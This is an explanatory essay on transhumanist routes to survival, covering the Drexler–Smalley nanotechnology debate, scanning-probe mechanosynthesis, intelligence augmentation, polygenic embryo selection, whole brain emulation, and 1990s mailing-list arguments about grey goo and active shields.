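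Garfinkel also thought that an arm could pick up a single atom but might not have the energy to let go of it. Drexler replied that the arm would rarely handle lone atoms. It would use specialised tools with a standard handle, each carrying a small group of atoms and performing one reaction. Garfinkel said that this restated the question, since in living things nearly every molecular fragment needs its own protein to handle it. Drexler answered that organic chemists and living organisms both make an enormous variety of products from a limited range of tools, which is true but does not establish which tools would work on the end of an arm.

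A machine that small also could not see the molecules it needed, because light of a short enough wavelength would be X-rays, and a nanomachine could not produce those without falling apart. Drexler's design does not require the machine to see. Molecules drift in a liquid until they fall into pockets on a rotor, each shaped to fit one kind of molecule. The rotor passes them to a belt, and from then on their positions are always known.

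The chemist Rick Danheiser said that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer "can't possibly exist". They contained four-sided rings of atoms that react even at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that the rings react with one another and would never come into contact inside a machine. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed.

Other critics doubted that the material would be stable. Drexler's stiffest parts are diamond-like, and the outer layers of a very small diamond sphere tend to rearrange into graphite. Defenders answer that hydrogen atoms attached to the surface can prevent this. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen around the outside, melts at about 270 °C and crystallises again unharmed. A large machine part full of gears and shafts is much more complicated, and each design would need checking.

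### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, the football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley supported ordinary nanotechnology. The introduction to his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) says that the "simple answer" to how soon we will see Drexler's robots is "never."

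Smalley's first objection was that a reaction involves perhaps ten atoms at once, and a machine that controlled each atom with its own finger would not have room for all the fingers. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off, which was also Garfinkel's worry. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that both are objections to mechanosynthesis, although Smalley presented them as reasons why robots could not copy themselves.

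Drexler answered in an open letter that his assemblers had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction, he argued, so a machine only has to position the molecule. He added that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wrote, it had "eluded us for centuries".

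Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and mechanical positioning would add control over where each reaction happened. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want" and of frightening children. His best argument there was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing case that more than a few reactions would work reliably this way.

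The claim about water has not held up well. In a letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse it, and experimenters were already making bonds in a vacuum with microscope tips. The claim about the short list is still reasonable, although Smalley could not show that the list was too short. Drexler had to show that a large set of reactions would work in sequence with almost no mistakes, but he had calculations for only some of them.

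### Energy, copying and staying in one piece

Rodney Brooks's doubts went beyond chemistry. In remarks that the Foresight Institute posted, he said he saw no evidence that a machine not based on biology could, even in principle, manage its energy supply, read and copy a description of itself, carry enough computing power to control its behaviour, or avoid being "ripped asunder" by nearby matter. Perhaps anything that copies itself has to use biology's methods and contain billions of atoms.

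Drexler usually replied to sceptics that cells are full of molecular machines and copy themselves all the time. This shows that molecular machinery can work, but it does not answer Brooks, who had asked about machines unlike cells. The calculations in *Nanosystems* on motors, computers, friction and radiation damage are a better reply, although Brooks could fairly say that calculations were not the evidence he had in mind.

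By 2003 Drexler had a proposal less exposed to these doubts. He told Smalley that the machinery would sit in a desktop "nanofactory" with conveyors and computers, which could build another nanofactory but would release no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Unlike a cell repair machine, a desktop factory can get power from a wall socket and instructions through a cable. The repair machine does not need to copy itself, which removes one of Brooks's difficulties, but it has to carry its equipment into a cell full of water and loose molecules. Freitas's solution is to seal the arm so that its inside stays clean. The arm's four million atoms do not include its base, power supply or controls, so the complete machine would be much larger.

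### Building with a microscope tip

Even if the machines would work, somebody has to build the first one without already having one. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler planned backwards from the diamond-building factory. The factory would come after smaller, simpler machines that make diamond-like parts in a sealed, inert space. Those would come after soft machines working in liquid, which would come after molecular blocks that either assemble themselves or are put in place with the help of a microscope tip. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes the two main approaches as proteins that assemble in liquid and scanning probes that work in a cold vacuum.

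A scanning probe microscope moves a very sharp tip over a surface and maps it by measuring either a tiny electric current or the force on the tip. The tip can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM used such a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at 4 K. The picture was remarkable, but the chemistry was rather easy, since xenon bonds so weakly that the atoms stay in place only when very cold.

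Rintamaki considers a 2003 Japanese experiment much more important. In a vacuum at 78 K, the researchers used mechanical force to lift single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put silicon atoms back. Silicon atoms form strong bonds, so this is fairly direct evidence against the "sticky fingers" objection, at least for one element on one surface.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of the US National Academies' review of the federal nanotechnology programme, covers other results. Hla and colleagues used a probe to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with a current from a probe tip. The pattern survived at room temperature, and further reactions could happen only at the bare spots. In 2004 researchers in Australia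 used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at the scale of atoms, but it saw a "vast gulf" between the slow, difficult experiments that do this and factory production. It calculated that industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, around 2046, if the smallest features in mass production kept halving in size about every five years. It also warned that the silicon transistor would stop working before features became that small, which might remove the commercial reason to keep shrinking them.

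A microscope that placed one atom a minute without a break would need almost eight years to place the four million atoms in Drexler's arm. According to a comment in Rintamaki's review, the process is slow because the device that moves the microscope's tip is large, and a nanoscale arm would not have this problem. The comment is right about how fast the arm could work, but that speed doesn't help anyone build the first arm.

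Progress after 2003 was modest. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a set of tools for building diamond, worked out entirely by calculation, and Rintamaki found no published experiments that had directly followed it up. Experimenters later arranged atoms into a one-kilobyte rewritable memory, though this too was a flat pattern on a surface. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to useful products: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Laboratories had reached the first, but as of May 2024 nobody had made a motor by mechanosynthesis.

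### Proteins, DNA and AI

Biology offers an easier start, because proteins and DNA fold and join up by themselves. The best demonstration is DNA origami, introduced by Paul Rothemund in 2006. He designed many short strands of DNA to stick to one long strand at particular places and hold it in shape. When he mixed, heated and cooled them, they formed billions of smiley faces, each about 200 nanometres across, as *Small Machines* recounts. That is twice the length of Drexler's proposed robotic arm. George Church's group at Harvard later made a DNA container that releases its payload when it meets certain molecules on a cell's surface, which may be the nearest thing yet to a medical nanorobot.

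Self-assembly has a limit, however, because nothing corrects its mistakes. The National Research Council's committee noted that the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an object with a million joints comes out perfect 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells get round this by checking and sorting parts as they go, and a factory would have to do the same.

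These materials are also soft, and an arm has to be stiff. Rintamaki thinks that only diamond-like material is stiff enough for molecular machines. A commenter on the critical blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* says the choice of material matters little for many purposes. If Rintamaki is right, soft machines are useful only if they can make something harder than themselves. There has been some progress. By 2006 chemists could make short chains of linked amino acids with chosen rigid shapes, and other researchers had modified a rotary motor from living cells so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it.

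AI has made protein design, the first step on this route, much easier. Drexler proposed this step in 1981, when nobody could design proteins reliably. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (2025) describes a model trained specially for protein work, and warns that computer tests of such models are often a poor guide to their real-world use. By mid-2026 a general-purpose model was good at carrying out protein-design procedures, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

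By 2006, the National Research Council reported, researchers had modified proteins to bind, or stick to, poison gas and explosives for use as sensors. An assembler needs this ability because the pockets on Drexler's rotor have to distinguish one molecule from another. It also needs to hold a reactive fragment at a known angle, move it to a chosen place, make it react there and nowhere else, let go, and repeat the cycle on instruction perhaps a million times a second. A protein that binds well only picks out its target molecule, which it meets by drifting about. Designing enzymes that speed up chosen reactions, and then machines with several moving parts, would be closer to the goal. AI may well help with both, but the designs still need testing in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that a protein machine can build the stiff parts for the next stage.

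### How near is it?

Physics very probably permits some mechanosynthesis, since people have done it. Whether it permits the full nanofactory is less certain, although no objection so far has ruled it out. The National Research Council's committee took a similar view. It thought that machinery for making large objects would have to combine a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's conclusion that the reliability of such systems is very hard to predict and that experiments to support a prediction did not seem to exist. The committee recommended doing such experiments.

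The route to strong nanotechnology is much less worked out. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, though written by proponents, says that "a great many technical challenges" stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) describes the positional assembly of molecules as "still in its infancy".

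Supporters say that few people have tried. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument with Smalley but lost the funding, and that the loss of scientific momentum did even more harm. This is a fair reason not to treat thirty years of slow progress as proof that the machines are impossible. But it doesn't help someone hoping to live until the machines arrive, because a technology that few people are working on will usually take longer. Humanity+ reported a guess of 2018 for the first assembler, give or take a decade. To meet even the latest date in that range, 2028, researchers would have to go from moving atoms about on a surface to building a working assembler in about two years.

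## How was greater intelligence supposed to help a person survive, and how far can it be raised?

Intelligence augmentation was partly a plan to produce smarter people, who might build an assembler in time for those who would otherwise not live to see one. Many transhumanists also wanted it for themselves, because they expected minds far more capable than ours to dominate the future and hoped to have such a mind.

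### Vinge's easier road

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk given at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, makes the best-known case for augmentation. Vinge observed that people who spoke of superhuman intelligence usually imagined an AI project, but that there were other routes to it. A computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent. A person and a computer might work so closely that the pair could be described the same way. Biologists might also find ways to improve the brain itself.

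Vinge thought augmentation was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Augmentation can leave most of the mind alone and add to it, whereas building a mind from scratch requires working out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that.

This was a sensible bet in 1993, but its weak point is the assumption that engineers have to understand a mind before they can build one, which Vinge expected to slow them down. Today's developers have built AI systems without that understanding, by training large networks on human writing and other data, and they know rather little about how the results work.

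A computer science department could have immediately started most of the projects he proposed. He wanted programs that let a person's intuition steer a computer through problems too large for either alone, and tools that combined computer graphics with an artist's eye. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one human and one computer. His other proposals included portable interfaces, decision aids in which user and program guided each other, and office networks that made a team cleverer than its members. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list.

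His biological proposals were more speculative. They included artificial limbs wired to the nerves, slow links into the brain for stroke patients and a much faster link into the optic nerve. He also suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with access to simulated neural structures.

Vinge judged the intelligence of a person and a computer working together. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard augmentation has gone very well, since most adults now carry the portable interface he asked for and use it to reach the internet. He also used chess as an example. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years a strong player with a program could beat a program playing alone, but programs are now so good that the human partner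 adds little. This kind of augmentation therefore keeps people ahead of programs only while they have something to contribute.

### What it had to do with dying

Smarter people should be able to solve ageing sooner. An abstract reproduced in *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), calls human capital "a major input to scientific progress". *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* argues that even a slight rise in intelligence across a whole population would probably have important effects on technology, because it would put more people at the top of the range. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If everyone gained six points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 215.

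Tripling the number of very clever scientists would not make ageing research three times as fast, because a trial of a treatment for ageing takes years however clever the people running it are. Drexler's fast AI engineers, similarly, could not make cells grow faster.

Vinge also saw a more personal connection between augmentation and survival. He liked augmentation partly because it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendence". In the best future he could imagine, human beings became their own successors and were kind to anyone who chose to stay as they were. He thought immortality would then be achievable, or at least a life as long as the universe could support. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) added that augmented researchers might be able to keep up with events as the Singularity approached. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) noted that many enthusiasts found augmentation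 a comforting path. To someone who kept getting smarter, the change might feel no stranger than earlier technological revolutions did to the people who lived through them.

A cure for ageing could save people who had never raised their own intelligence, but to take part in the transition they had to be augmented themselves, and in time. Some of the methods below might help with the cure but could never augment the adults who hoped to take part.

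### Yudkowsky writes to Marc Andreessen

In November 1996 a member of the Extropians' mailing list shared part of a *Fortune* profile of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape. Talking about nanotechnology, Andreessen had told the reporter that "there's no reason death should happen" and "no reason decay shouldn't be totally repairable". Sullivan (1996), in *MEDIA*, pointed out that Andreessen was worth more than $100 million and could fund research. Several members talked about asking him to join, but nobody invited him.

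Five days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17, wrote to Andreessen in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He said that Andreessen knew about the material utopia nanotechnology might bring but not about the "far more powerful intelligence enhancement technologies". If people could redesign their bodies, he argued, they could redesign their minds too. They need not feel pain or hold only seven items in short-term memory, and they might think millions of times faster. Yudkowsky expected the era of merely human intelligence to end long before nanotechnology became as common as in *The Diamond Age*, a novel Andreessen had praised.

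The message included a short calculation. Computers double in speed every eighteen months. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the computers of 1996 managed 10¹². Closing a gap of 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, which leads to 2021. From then on computers do the research, so every doubling in their speed halves the wait for the next one:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

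By this reasoning, computing power would become infinite after three more years, and Yudkowsky put the Singularity at about 2025. He didn't take this literally, and told Andreessen that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". Bacteria also double quickly, but a dish of them doesn't keep doubling for the four days it would take to outweigh the world.

In this calculation, computers catch up with human researchers and then overtake them, while the humans get no smarter. Yudkowsky used "intelligence enhancement" for anything that produced more intelligence, in a person or a machine. He ranked it above nanotechnology because better minds could invent nanotechnology, while a nanotechnologist with a perfect body would still have an ordinary mind. That reason applied equally to people and machines. Andreessen might reasonably have wanted to know which kind of enhancement was being proposed,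 because an intelligent machine does not by itself lengthen anyone's life.

### Vinge's doubts

Vinge had hoped that augmentation would be clearly safer than the alternatives, but he admitted that it was not. Augmenting individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved in deadly competition and still carry the instincts for it, while a machine designed from scratch might be gentler. In 2005 he credited a friend, Mike Gannis, with a sharper version of this point. Gannis said that if we were going to turn ourselves into gods, "there is only one person I would trust to be first", and patted himself on the chest.

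The elite may not include the person who hopes to survive. To address this problem, Vinge proposed spreading the benefits as widely as possible and encouraging public research, since nobody could stop armies from doing the work in secret. By 2010 he was also distinguishing between sudden and gradual augmentation. He did not think a sudden, extreme augmentation would be especially safe, but the change might also happen gradually.

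Vinge also had doubts about what endless life would do to a person. He thought a mind that never grew could not really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a tape loop than a person. It would have to grow, but he wondered how much "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown so far could have for the one it started as. On this view, growth would turn the person who wanted to survive into somebody else.

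Whether this counts as dying depends on what makes someone the same person over time. A well-known answer, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), relies on psychological links. You have a direct link to yourself yesterday if you remember something you did then, or still hold a belief or intention you held then. There are many such links over one day and perhaps few over fifty years, but each day still overlaps strongly with the next. Parfit calls this chain of overlaps continuity. A later person is you if the chain is unbroken and has not split into two.

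If you keep 99 per cent of your links each year, 37 per cent are left after a century and about one in 23,000 after a thousand years. The chain never breaks, so by this theory you have survived. Vinge supposes that his growing mind keeps everything the original had and adds vastly more, so by the same theory it is fairly clearly the same person.

Vinge could reply that he was asking whether a person's present concerns would last. Parfit himself thought that direct links matter more than the chain does, and a mind might keep every memory of its early life without keeping any of its early wishes. You could remember longing to see your daughter grow up, for example, but no longer feel that longing. An unbroken chain therefore does not guarantee that somebody with your present concerns will be around in the year 5000.

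The theory also gives a reason to augment gradually, because an operation that replaced most of your beliefs and intentions overnight would break the chain, even if you woke up remembering your old life perfectly. Vinge estimated that the tape loop problem would start after a few thousand years, so someone who expects to die in 2050 can accept augmentation now and deal with that problem later.

### Drugs and implants

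All this assumes that people can be made much smarter. Ten days before writing to Andreessen, Yudkowsky had announced a reason to doubt that this would be easy. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) called it Algernon's Law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose new intelligence does not last: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If one small chemical change made people smarter without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already.

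The law does not always hold, because a change that would have harmed our ancestors may not harm us. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal to a hungry forager but would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food. A useful drug may therefore exist, but nobody has found one that makes a healthy, rested adult much more intelligent. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil mostly help tired people concentrate. *SRG 4*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the gains from present methods, such as better nutrition, as modest. Nutrition matters most early in life, when iodine deficiency can do permanent damage, so adults cannot get most of that benefit.

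Implants have helped patients a good deal, but it is much less obvious what a healthy person would gain. Vinge predicted that an implant carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and surgeons have since implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. He also estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry a million bits a second or more, but a sighted person's eye already uses that nerve, and a screen can send information to the eye without surgery. Bostrom has also doubted that implants would help healthy people much.

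A wide connection that added to the brain's own pathways would be new. In his 2010 talk, Vinge borrowed the writer David Brin's idea that a computer might act as an extra outer layer of the brain, supplying as much processing power as anyone wanted while the living part supplied the desires and goals. He had already explained in 1993 that this would be hard. Pushing a grid of electrodes into a finished brain "certainly won't do it", since nothing in the brain has grown to use them. He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, which was why he wanted experiments on animal embryos. The most ambitious kind of implant would then not help anyone whose brain had already formed.

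### Choosing among embryos

The method with the best numerical estimates also starts before birth. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Clinics already test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so a company adds up the variants an embryo carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with higher test scores in large studies of adults. The total is called a polygenic score, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest one.

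How much they should expect to gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, depends on two numbers:

expected gain = (expected maximum of n random draws) × (spread of predicted scores among the embryos)

Each embryo is treated as a draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The best of two draws averages 0.56, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. The best of a thousand averages only 3.24, so going from ten embryos to a thousand roughly doubles the gain.

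Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did this sum for IQ in 2014. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a spread of 7.5 points and simulated ten million couples. The best of ten embryos came out 11.5 points above average, which is what the formula gives:

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5

The blog's author called this the difference between a clerical and a professional job, and considered 7.5 a conservative figure because siblings' IQs spread by 7 to 11 points. But parents can select only on the score, not on a future child's IQ, and the score captures only a fraction of what makes siblings differ.

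Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, worked out how large that fraction was. If a score explains a share r² of the differences in IQ across the population, the spread among embryos from the same parents is

15 × r / √2

The √2 is there because siblings share half of the variation in their scores. The formula gives a spread of 7.5 points only if r² is 50 per cent. The score that Karavani and colleagues tested on 919 young Greek men explained 4.3 per cent, which gives a spread of 2.2 points and a gain of 3.4 from the best of ten. When they simulated embryos from the men's genomes, the average gain was about 3. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, and the gain from the best of five was about 2.5.

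Scores have since improved, and by April 2026 the best one explained 16.4 per cent of the variation in a short reasoning test among people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Part of that reflects family background, which is the same for all of a couple's embryos. Comparing 4,642 pairs of siblings removed this effect and lowered the score's correlation with the test from 0.41 to 0.36. At the lower correlation, the best of ten embryos should gain 5.8 points.

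The gain may be higher because the test is noisy. It has only 13 questions, and the same person can do rather differently on it from one occasion to the next, which hides some of what the score predicts. A standard correction for this noise raises the gain to about 7.3 points, provided the noise is unrelated to the genes.

| Predictor | Spread among embryos (IQ points) | Best of five | Best of ten |
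|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, 2014 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues' score, 2019 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Best score in 2026, as measured | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Best score in 2026, corrected for a noisy test | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The gain has roughly doubled since 2019 and is about half to two-thirds of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed. However, the 2026 score is a commercial product and its makers have kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. It also works less well for people with little European ancestry and is about two-thirds as strong in African Americans. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), using other data, found that scores of this kind lost more of their predictive power within families.

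There is also a limit to how much further such scores can improve. Gwern estimated in *Embryo selection* that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the differences in IQ, which would allow a gain of about 9 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used a lower figure, taken from sibling comparisons, and concluded that even a perfect score of this type would add only about 6. The best score so far almost reaches that limit before correction for noise and passes it afterwards, so the limit was probably too low, though nobody has yet shown that 9 points is achievable.

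These are averages, and even with the 2026 score, a child's IQ could easily fall 27 points above or below the prediction. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families with grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of cases, and height scores were far better predictors than IQ scores. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the average person's result differs by 8 points when they retake an IQ test a month later, which is more than the whole gain.

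Companies are selling embryo selection anyway. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes one, Herasight, that ranks embryos by a "polygenic longevity index" and tells customers that most of them will gain between one and four years of healthy life, though for the child rather than themselves. The post also reports a test on twenty embryos, in which the healthiest had a predicted gain of 1.66 years.

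*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, notes that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic embryo screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it is not ready. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, found that differences between embryos in breast cancer scores were usually modest, and it advises against routinely using the scores on their own to choose embryos. Neither paper is about intelligence, but a score for IQ has the same problems and measures something harder to define.

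### Editing, and selecting again and again

Embryo selection can only choose among the embryos the parents produce, while gene editing could in principle improve any embryo. Gwern's older notes, *Embryo editing*, start from one of the largest effects then reported, a variant that adds about half an IQ point. About half of all copies are already the better version, so editing the variant without checking it first would gain a quarter of a point on average. At that rate, gaining ten points would take forty edits, and most known variants have smaller effects.

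The effects of gene edits add up, and they aren't limited by the number of embryos available, as gains from embryo selection are. But a variant associated with higher scores often just sits near the one that causes them, and editing the wrong variant would do nothing. Each additional edit also risks damaging something. By 2018, a scientist in China had edited embryos that became living children. The attempt to change just one gene caused an international scandal.

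Shulman and Bostrom were more interested in repeating selection over many generations in the laboratory. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the method in its present form in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Ten rounds would take about five years and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. For IQ, three standard deviations is 45 points. The main technical obstacle is making viable eggs and sperm from stem cells. The children would be less closely related to the people who paid for them than ordinary children are to their parents, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

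In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection without this method to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. One reason is that the selected children need decades to grow up and train as scientists. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 may be doing useful research by about 2052. By then, a person who was 40 in 2026 will be 66, and one who was 60 will be 86, if still alive.

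There will also be few of these children at first. If one baby in a hundred gained six points, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 2.5 per cent, which would probably bring a cure for ageing forward only a little. None of these methods makes living adults smarter, so they wouldn't help a transhumanist take part in the Singularity in person, though they could give him or her cleverer children.

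### Uploading

Uploading is the only method here that could raise an adult's intelligence and also get rid of the ageing body. Once a mind runs on a computer, its owner can run it faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and did not think speed alone would produce anything very profound. He asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Weak superhumanity would still be enough for anyone who mainly wants to stay alive, or to do several centuries of thinking in a few days.

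Whole brain emulation has also made the most visible progress. It starts from a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections. The post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes how one group used an adult fruit fly's connectome to simulate its whole brain with very simple neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The wiring alone determined much of how the simulation behaved, which was encouraging, although the simulated brain had no body.

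In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, added a simulated body to a model of a fly's brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae, controlled by 139,255 model neurons and about fifty million connections. None of its movements are prerecorded. But the strength of the connections never changes, so the fly cannot form a memory. A human upload with that limitation might know who it was but could not remember anything that happened after the upload.

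A better map followed in September, covering a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that serves as its spinal cord. It includes about 166,700 neurons, with the connections through the neck intact. Google, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge University took ten years to make it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that people spent 44 person-years just correcting the computer's tracing. Two days after publication, a graduate student at Georgia Tech working with GPT-6 Astra had connected the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft. This is more or less the human and computer team that Vinge had asked for. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that other enthusiasts soon had the fly playing Doom.

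These demonstrations looked more impressive than they were. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the ones whose code was available and concluded that most did not run the full loop from the senses to movement. His main point was that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had trained heavily on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

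A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with 70 million for a mouse and 140,000 for a fly, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). If correcting the map took as much work per neuron as it did for the male fly, a mouse brain would need about 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million. The human estimate is too low, because each human neuron also has far more connections. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map $7–21 billion.

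Automation should greatly reduce the cost of mapping neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows it falling from about $16,000 a neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 a neuron, mapping a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which a large government could afford. The cost of computing is less of an obstacle. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* mentions test simulations that approach the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons.

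Researchers most lack data on how living neurons behave. The 2025 report found that nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with some 300 neurons. A map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strong the connections are or how their strength changes with experience, and a person's memories may depend on both. The report suggests that faithful copies of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, may be possible within the decade. For human brains, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades.

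Even a few decades could be soon enough for someone who is 30 today, or for a well-preserved brain. But a general model of a human brain would not be a copy of any particular person. Copying a person requires a scan that captures their memories and a way to read those memories from the scan. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, supports a campaign that offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of any animal's brain. No one had won the prize by the end of 2025.

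## Why did some transhumanists want AI to arrive before nanotechnology?

They feared that strong nanotechnology would lead to a war that could kill everyone, and they thought that only a mind more capable than ours could prevent it. Uploading looked decades too late to help, so they wanted AI first. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this argument most fully, between 1997 and 2000, largely in disputes with other members of the Extropians' mailing list.

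### Grey goo and active shields

Assemblers were both attractive and dangerous because they could build more assemblers. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that takes a thousand seconds to copy itself. After ten hours the population would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. Within two days it would outweigh the Earth, if it had not run out of raw material long before. "Grey goo" is an accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler's proposed defence was an "active shield", a large population of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

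The list's members soon came to worry less about accidents than about goo designed as a weapon, which they called black goo, or later red goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) argued that machines able to consume the whole biosphere would be hard to design and were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that nobody needs a machine that can copy itself unaided, because ten machines could together build an eleventh from plans broadcast to them. This would be slower but would still produce all the machines people wanted.

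### Could anyone defend a city?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist with a background in neuroscience, thought defence would be easier than attack. In August 1997 he sketched an immune system for a city or a body. Diamond-like walls would divide the city or body into sealed compartments, and fine sensors inside the walls would detect anything boring through. If attackers got into one compartment, the neighbouring compartments would thicken their walls and starve the attackers of energy. Meanwhile the defenders would mass-produce "antibodies", very simple devices that stick to one kind of attacker and clump it together. Sandberg expected the antibodies to multiply faster than the goo, because the goo would have to copy itself, break in and defend itself all at once.

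Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied that if the goo can destroy one compartment, it can destroy the next in the same way, until the city is "the size of an apple core". He called this "destruction by induction". The argument fails only if no attacker can destroy even one compartment, or if the defenders rebuild faster than the goo destroys. A surrounded city has limited material to rebuild with, whereas the goo around it might have the rest of the planet. An attacker could also use nuclear weapons. Sandberg complained that he was designing a defence against grey goo, and that one could defeat any shield by imagining a large enough disaster, such as a supernova. But Yudkowsky was entitled to include nuclear weapons, because they already existed.

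The induction argument works against a city that stands alone. In response, Sandberg proposed putting immune systems everywhere, protecting the Himalayas, the squirrels and the grass as well as the people, so that a sea of goo could never form. Yudkowsky accepted that a defence would need this. They still disagreed about whether anyone could cover the whole Earth in time, and neither could settle the question. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew nothing about the relevant molecular details. He based part of his picture of the fighting on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid in which one stray particle can wreck a large structure. He also conceded that defenders would have one advantage, because making a mass of goo inert is easier than keeping it active.

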